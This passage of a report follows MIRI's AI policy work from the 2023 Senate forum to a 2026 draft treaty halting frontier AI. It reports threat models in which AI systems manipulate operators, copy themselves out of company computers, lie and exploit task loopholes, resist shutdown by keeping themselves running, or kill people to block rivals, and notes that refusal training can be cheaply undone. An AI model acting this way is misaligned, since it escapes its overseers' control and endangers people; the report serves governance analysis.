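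The harshest response came from two critics of the AI industry, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They read Miller's account aloud on their podcast, in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). Bender compared the p(doom) exercise to late-night dormitory talk and wanted lawmakers to work on privacy, labour rights and the testing of automated systems. Hanna called MIRI a "wild organization" and pointed out that Yudkowsky had no relevant degree. They were reacting to the p(doom) question and the guest list, and did not discuss Bourgon's written statement, whose demand for compulsory testing they might have found close to their own.

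Ng remained unpersuaded. Thubron reports in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that after the forum, Ng tried to get ChatGPT to kill everyone and failed. His test has little bearing on the statement, since Bourgon was warning about future systems.

Very few direct replies to the statement exist, so there is little evidence of what senators or other experts thought of the coalition, Bourgon's most ambitious proposal.

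### Schumer's conclusions and the 2024 roadmap

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. AI could bring great benefits and serious risks. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer if the leading companies became more open. The government had to create and enforce guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom. Research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk", so the federal government should help it happen quickly in the United States.

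Bourgon could welcome the last two of the four points. It was unusual for a Senate majority leader to speak of existential risk from AI as something for the government to reduce. But Schumer wanted faster research, while Bourgon thought alignment might take generations and wanted developers to wait for it. Schumer's hopes for openness were also hard to reconcile with Bourgon's wish to keep powerful systems secure. The four points did not include licensing, hardware controls or an international ban.

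Mike Rounds, a Republican and one of the forum's hosts, told Axios that the hosts were looking at "five or six" bills but declined to name them. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer considered bipartisan, comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious". Licensing had already met with scepticism at the second forum, in October, before Bourgon took part, according to Axios (2023).

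In May 2024 the four hosts, calling themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap based on the nine forums and three earlier briefings for senators. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer presented it as an effort to "enhance but also regulate" the technology. The best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The group asked Senate committees to look further into most other subjects. Fortune (2024) still expected passing laws to be tough.

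Some of what Bourgon wanted appeared in the roadmap in a weaker form. The group asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. It also wanted them to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and consider whether high-end chips should have built-in security mechanisms. The group did not propose a licensing office, a chip registry or an agreement to hold off building smarter-than-human AI.

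Bourgon cannot take much credit for the overlap. Several others at the forum had also asked for testing, and Biden's executive order already had people discussing it before the forum met.

The complaints of the roadmap's loudest critics were closer to Haven's concerns than to Bourgon's. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in its *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024) that the roadmap offered almost nothing on policing, immigration or workers' rights. Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, warned in its *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that the $32 billion might go to the corporations that already dominated AI.

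### The proposals up to December 2026

Before Bourgon recommended licensing, Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested it to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included it in a framework that September. In September 2025, the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. By December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring a licence or government approval for frontier AI.

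Opponents of regulation also won an important fight in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, calls Casado's part in defeating the bill a "winning crusade".

Federal policy on evaluations first moved away from what Bourgon had asked for. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirement, on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account of his policy, Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI, after Congress had refused to do so. The magazine reports that by March 2026, with the midterm elections coming, he had begun to accept some regulation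 in the areas that most worried the public. Federal law still did not require companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release, but the companies took part voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Bourgon had proposed a power to stop a company's project in an emergency, but Congress never gave the agency that power.

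The idea of tracking chips gained more support, partly because it appeals to people who want to keep American chips out of China but are not concerned about human extinction. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location. The bill is narrower than the registry Bourgon wanted, which would also record who owned the chips and how they were used. In a May 2026 interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg 2026), Bourgon said that most of the technology for checking a chip's location already existed. He said the harder problem was making chips that an untrustworthy owner could not tamper with, and he thought the United States was moving much too slowly.

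Export controls were the one part of Bourgon's plan that the government was already carrying out. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and had tightened the rules a year later. The Biden administration extended the controls to much of the world in January 2025, but the Trump administration cancelled that extension in May and announced in December that it would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. Bourgon wanted export controls to enforce a ban that the United States would itself obey, whereas both administrations used them to stay ahead of China.

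The international coalition did not come about. Bourgon told Greenberg in May 2026 that the American and Chinese governments did not even have a good official channel for discussing AI. They had agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, and he took this as a sign that small agreements were possible. He suggested that they next agree to limit the public release of downloadable models with dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, because each government could easily check whether the other's companies were complying.

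## MIRI's new strategy and its work from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, about a month after the forum, Bourgon published a new strategy for MIRI with three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to build support for such an agreement. The third was to continue some research, partly on alignment and partly in support of the other two. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on.

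Bourgon's conditions for ending the halt were the two he had given the senators, but for the halt itself he pointed readers to the indefinite moratorium in Yudkowsky's TIME article. If governments lacked the will for that, the fallback was an "off switch" they could use later. A serious but survivable AI disaster might one day alarm policymakers, who could then act faster if the groundwork already existed.

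"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. The staff poll from autumn 2023 helps explain why. The median forecast was nine years to AGI, and most respondents expected it in under ten. The mean was 14.6 years, but one researcher's answer of 52 had pulled it up. Forecasts from a small group who had all chosen to work at MIRI are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. But if alignment might take generations, as Bourgon had told the senators, people with these forecasts could not expect research to finish in time.

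He cited the Senate forum as evidence that policymakers had become more receptive. He was heartened that Schumer asked about p(doom) and that senators and their staff took notes, and he wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023. The forum showed that senators would discuss extinction, but not that they would act on it, and the roadmap that followed in May proposed no halt. The interest may not have lasted either. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on AI's threat to human existence and said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. Schumer's forum was arguably one such discussion, but Sanders evidently did not think it had led to much.

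### The debate over the change

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communications, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. She thought government advisers and AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She wanted MIRI to work out how regulators could measure danger and set safety standards. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years, and she was right to doubt that Congress would act quickly.

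Readers argued about the strategy on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, and elsewhere. One complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem, since people who are told an approach can't work are less likely to make it work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research. A more sympathetic reader, who had also found MIRI's pessimism demoralising, replied that if the solutions were out of reach, it was good to say so. This reader thought MIRI should do what it believed would work, and not keep up a hopeless project to trick others into trying.

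Another commenter doubted that the solutions were out of reach. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. This is a good reason not to treat MIRI's failure as proof that alignment is hopeless, but it gives little reason to expect a breakthrough within nine years.

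The computer scientist Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, worried about its credibility. Dai thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and was probably now overconfident that alignment was hard. If it built its whole message on that difficulty and alignment then seemed to progress, people would stop listening to MIRI, and perhaps to everyone else calling for a pause. Even illusory progress could do this, because most people could not tell the difference. Dai was no optimist, and put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about the same. ("Doom" here included losing most of the future's potential value, as well as extinction.)

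A commenter called orthonormal answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong. A MIRI employee agreed, and added that MIRI did not rely on this one claim. The employee said policymakers could easily confirm that alignment was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it, but would struggle to confirm that a solution was generations away. But the employee also admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise Dai had raised, that nobody would solve alignment in time.

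Dai suggested other arguments, including that people could not yet be trusted with the powers an obedient AI would give them. The employee thought this argument might backfire, because a government that believed it could control superintelligence, and feared what its rivals would do with it, would have a reason to build it first.

Supporters of the new strategy thought AI was advancing too fast for alignment research to catch up, so the only choice was to slow AI down. Some asked what people should do with the extra time. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should make people smarter before attempting alignment, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers. Several readers wanted MIRI to fund such work, but MIRI preferred to encourage others. One reader said that MIRI's support for copying minds was a reason to trust MIRI less, because whoever owned the server would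 have absolute power over the copy.

### The Romney letter and "shut it down"

MIRI acted on part of Thiergart's advice within months. In spring 2024 it began building a Technical Governance Team to design the technical side of AI regulation, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members. Stewart reported that MIRI hoped to have five to eight people on the team by the end of the year.

On 17 May the team sent comments to the office of Senator Mitt Romney, who, with Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had proposed a framework for extreme risks from AI. MIRI cited Bourgon's statement for its warning that there was a "significant chance" of an existential risk, but left out his stronger claim that extinction was the most likely outcome if developers went ahead too soon.

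The senators' framework dealt with people who misuse AI. MIRI mainly asked for it to also cover dangerous behaviour by the systems themselves, such as launching a cyberattack to get more resources, manipulating their operators or copying themselves out of a company's computers. Companies would have to test for this during training as well as before release, because a system could do harm before any customer used it. MIRI also wanted outside auditors, and warned that anyone who obtained a model could quickly and cheaply undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

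The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match such a model two years later with an eighth of the computation and avoid the rules. MIRI therefore wanted the regulator to be able to lower the threshold.

The letter contained no call for a halt. Twelve days later, MIRI published its communications strategy, which gave its objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI ("shut it down"). The two positions are compatible, since tests and audits could help prepare for a halt. But Romney's staff would not have learned from the letter what MIRI wanted most. Bourgon's statement, which the letter cited, also contained a narrower demand than the one MIRI was about to announce.

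### The book

MIRI's communications staff put more effort into lasting works than into quick responses to the news. The most prominent was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out in September 2025. MIRI (2025) told potential donors that it became a New York Times bestseller. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's, humanity will go extinct. Bourgon had told the senators much the same in 2023, but in less absolute terms.

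In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that nobody can test such a prediction, as Haven had also argued to the senators. (This is Matthew Barnett, not MIRI's Peter Barnett.) They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and began by acknowledging that critics say their own work endangers the world.

MIRI's governance researchers did offer evidence that people can check. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) pointed out that AI models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, and that users can easily trick them into producing forbidden material. If companies cannot solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to be ready for the harder ones. But Scher and colleagues expected the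 hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. On that view, good behaviour by today's models proves little. The complaint about testing therefore has some force, though the prediction could still be true.

They also described how loss of control could lead to extinction, a step Bourgon had left out. An AI system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not require human survival.

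### The draft international agreement

In May 2025 the governance team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the team found that three of them carried an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe. In the other, humanity builds an off switch and then probably uses it to halt frontier development for a long time. The off switch had been a fallback in January 2024, but it was now the first stage of the plan.

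That November, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and chip clusters against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | Bourgon's coalition, 2023 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What members give up** | Building smarter-than-human AI. Companies could still develop weaker frontier systems. | Training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of an existing model with more than 10²³, and research that advances AI toward superintelligence. |
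| **Smaller training runs** | No threshold. | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and developers may use only listed techniques. Below 10²², developers need no permission. |
| **Chips** | A US registry of advanced chips at first. Eventually, all frontier hardware sits in a limited number of monitored clusters. | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Countries have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. |
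| **Verification** | Research into how to tell whether a cluster is developing AI. | Inspectors have physical access to the chips. Governments also use satellites, other intelligence, interviews with researchers and protected whistleblowers. |
| **Countries that stay outside** | Export controls. | Export controls, then diplomacy and sanctions, then unspecified means of disrupting the work. |

The largest difference is that the draft would stop frontier development as soon as it took effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models, and the coalition could make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The draft is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's TIME article than to Bourgon's statement,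 although it would keep running the large clusters that Yudkowsky wanted to shut down.

It also addresses how to tell a permitted frontier system from a forbidden one, a question Bourgon had left open. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they set limits on training computation instead. They would treat any unauthorised training above these limits, which they describe as best guesses, as an attempt to build superintelligence.

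The limits on training and on clusters reinforce each other. Even at full speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP and about two years for one of 10²⁴, so someone who hid a cluster of that size would gain little from it.

This protection gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is why they would restrict research as well as chips. A month later, a post by the same team suggested that the computation needed for abilities that leading models already have might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that would take sixteen hidden chips two years with this year's algorithms could take them about twelve days with next year's. A model of that size is probably not dangerous in itself, but the safety margin would disappear quickly.

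The draft's success would therefore depend heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues are reassured that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and that governments could interview them. But an inspector can find out where a researcher works much more easily than what the researcher is thinking about. And as AI does more of the research, monitoring these people will reveal less of it.

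Chips are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate ones a tenth of that size. To find smaller ones, each country would have to search its own territory, using sales records and the police. International inspectors would oversee the search because the country's rivals would have to be satisfied that it was done properly.

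China's role is also new. In 2023 Bourgon had written of coordination among allied countries, but under the draft the United States and China would lead the coalition together, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would create a greater risk of such abuse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

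They suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work. This condition is more specific than the consensus Bourgon asked for, but meeting it could still take decades.

Their case for the treaty depends less on MIRI's own forecasts than Bourgon's statement did. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be intolerable, and that a halt would also reduce the dangers of misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power. Dai had urged MIRI to broaden its argument in this way. They concede that no government is yet willing to sign such an agreement, and propose small first steps to build trust.

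### MIRI in 2026

MIRI's budget did not grow much under the new strategy. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Its reserves had fallen to $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it did not know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for policy and communications.

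In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants for work on threats to humanity's future, promised to match the first $1.6 million. In the discussion under one copy of MIRI's appeal (2025), a reader asked why a rational donor should choose it over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, defended its theoretical research, the book and the governance team. By summer 2026, MIRI had received donations that it said would allow "bigger, bolder plans".

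Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky still led MIRI. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had done most of the talking to policymakers and national security officials, and the organisation wanted to hire people with policy experience to help them (MIRI, 2025). The gap in expertise that had worried Bourgon in 2023 remained in 2025.

MIRI still supported a little alignment research at the end of 2024, but several of its researchers had left. In the discussion under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024), one participant said that a new group called AFFINE had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but had received only relatively small amounts. The departures made it harder for MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to help regulators, as Thiergart had hoped it would.

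Most of the research MIRI publishes now concerns how to enforce a halt. In 2026 its governance team studied how to catch developers who secretly spread a training run across many sites, and whether limits on the connections between chips could prevent training. In August the team published a project on what happens to computing thresholds as developers get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer. This matters because the draft agreement limits training but not use.

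MIRI's outreach became faster and broader. According to *Announcing*, its newsletter from the end of June 2026, MIRI had started a daily news service called AI StopWatch. The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, and MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would go on to read about extinction. MIRI had also published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling on the United States to lead a global halt, and it asked readers to press their representatives to support one.

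In the second half of the year, Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, wrote a piece that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Scher began by observing that policymakers had only recently learned of the danger from superintelligence. That autumn, MIRI told its supporters that the global conversation had begun, citing a public resignation at Anthropic, calls by AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

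On its website, MIRI says that its earlier efforts failed, and that the only reasonable response is to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment. Taken literally, this goes beyond its draft agreement, which would allow small training runs and specialised systems. MIRI's latest memo, in early December 2026, warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running without human help, so people could not rely on being able to shut them down. If so, governments would need their off switch ready before such agents exist.
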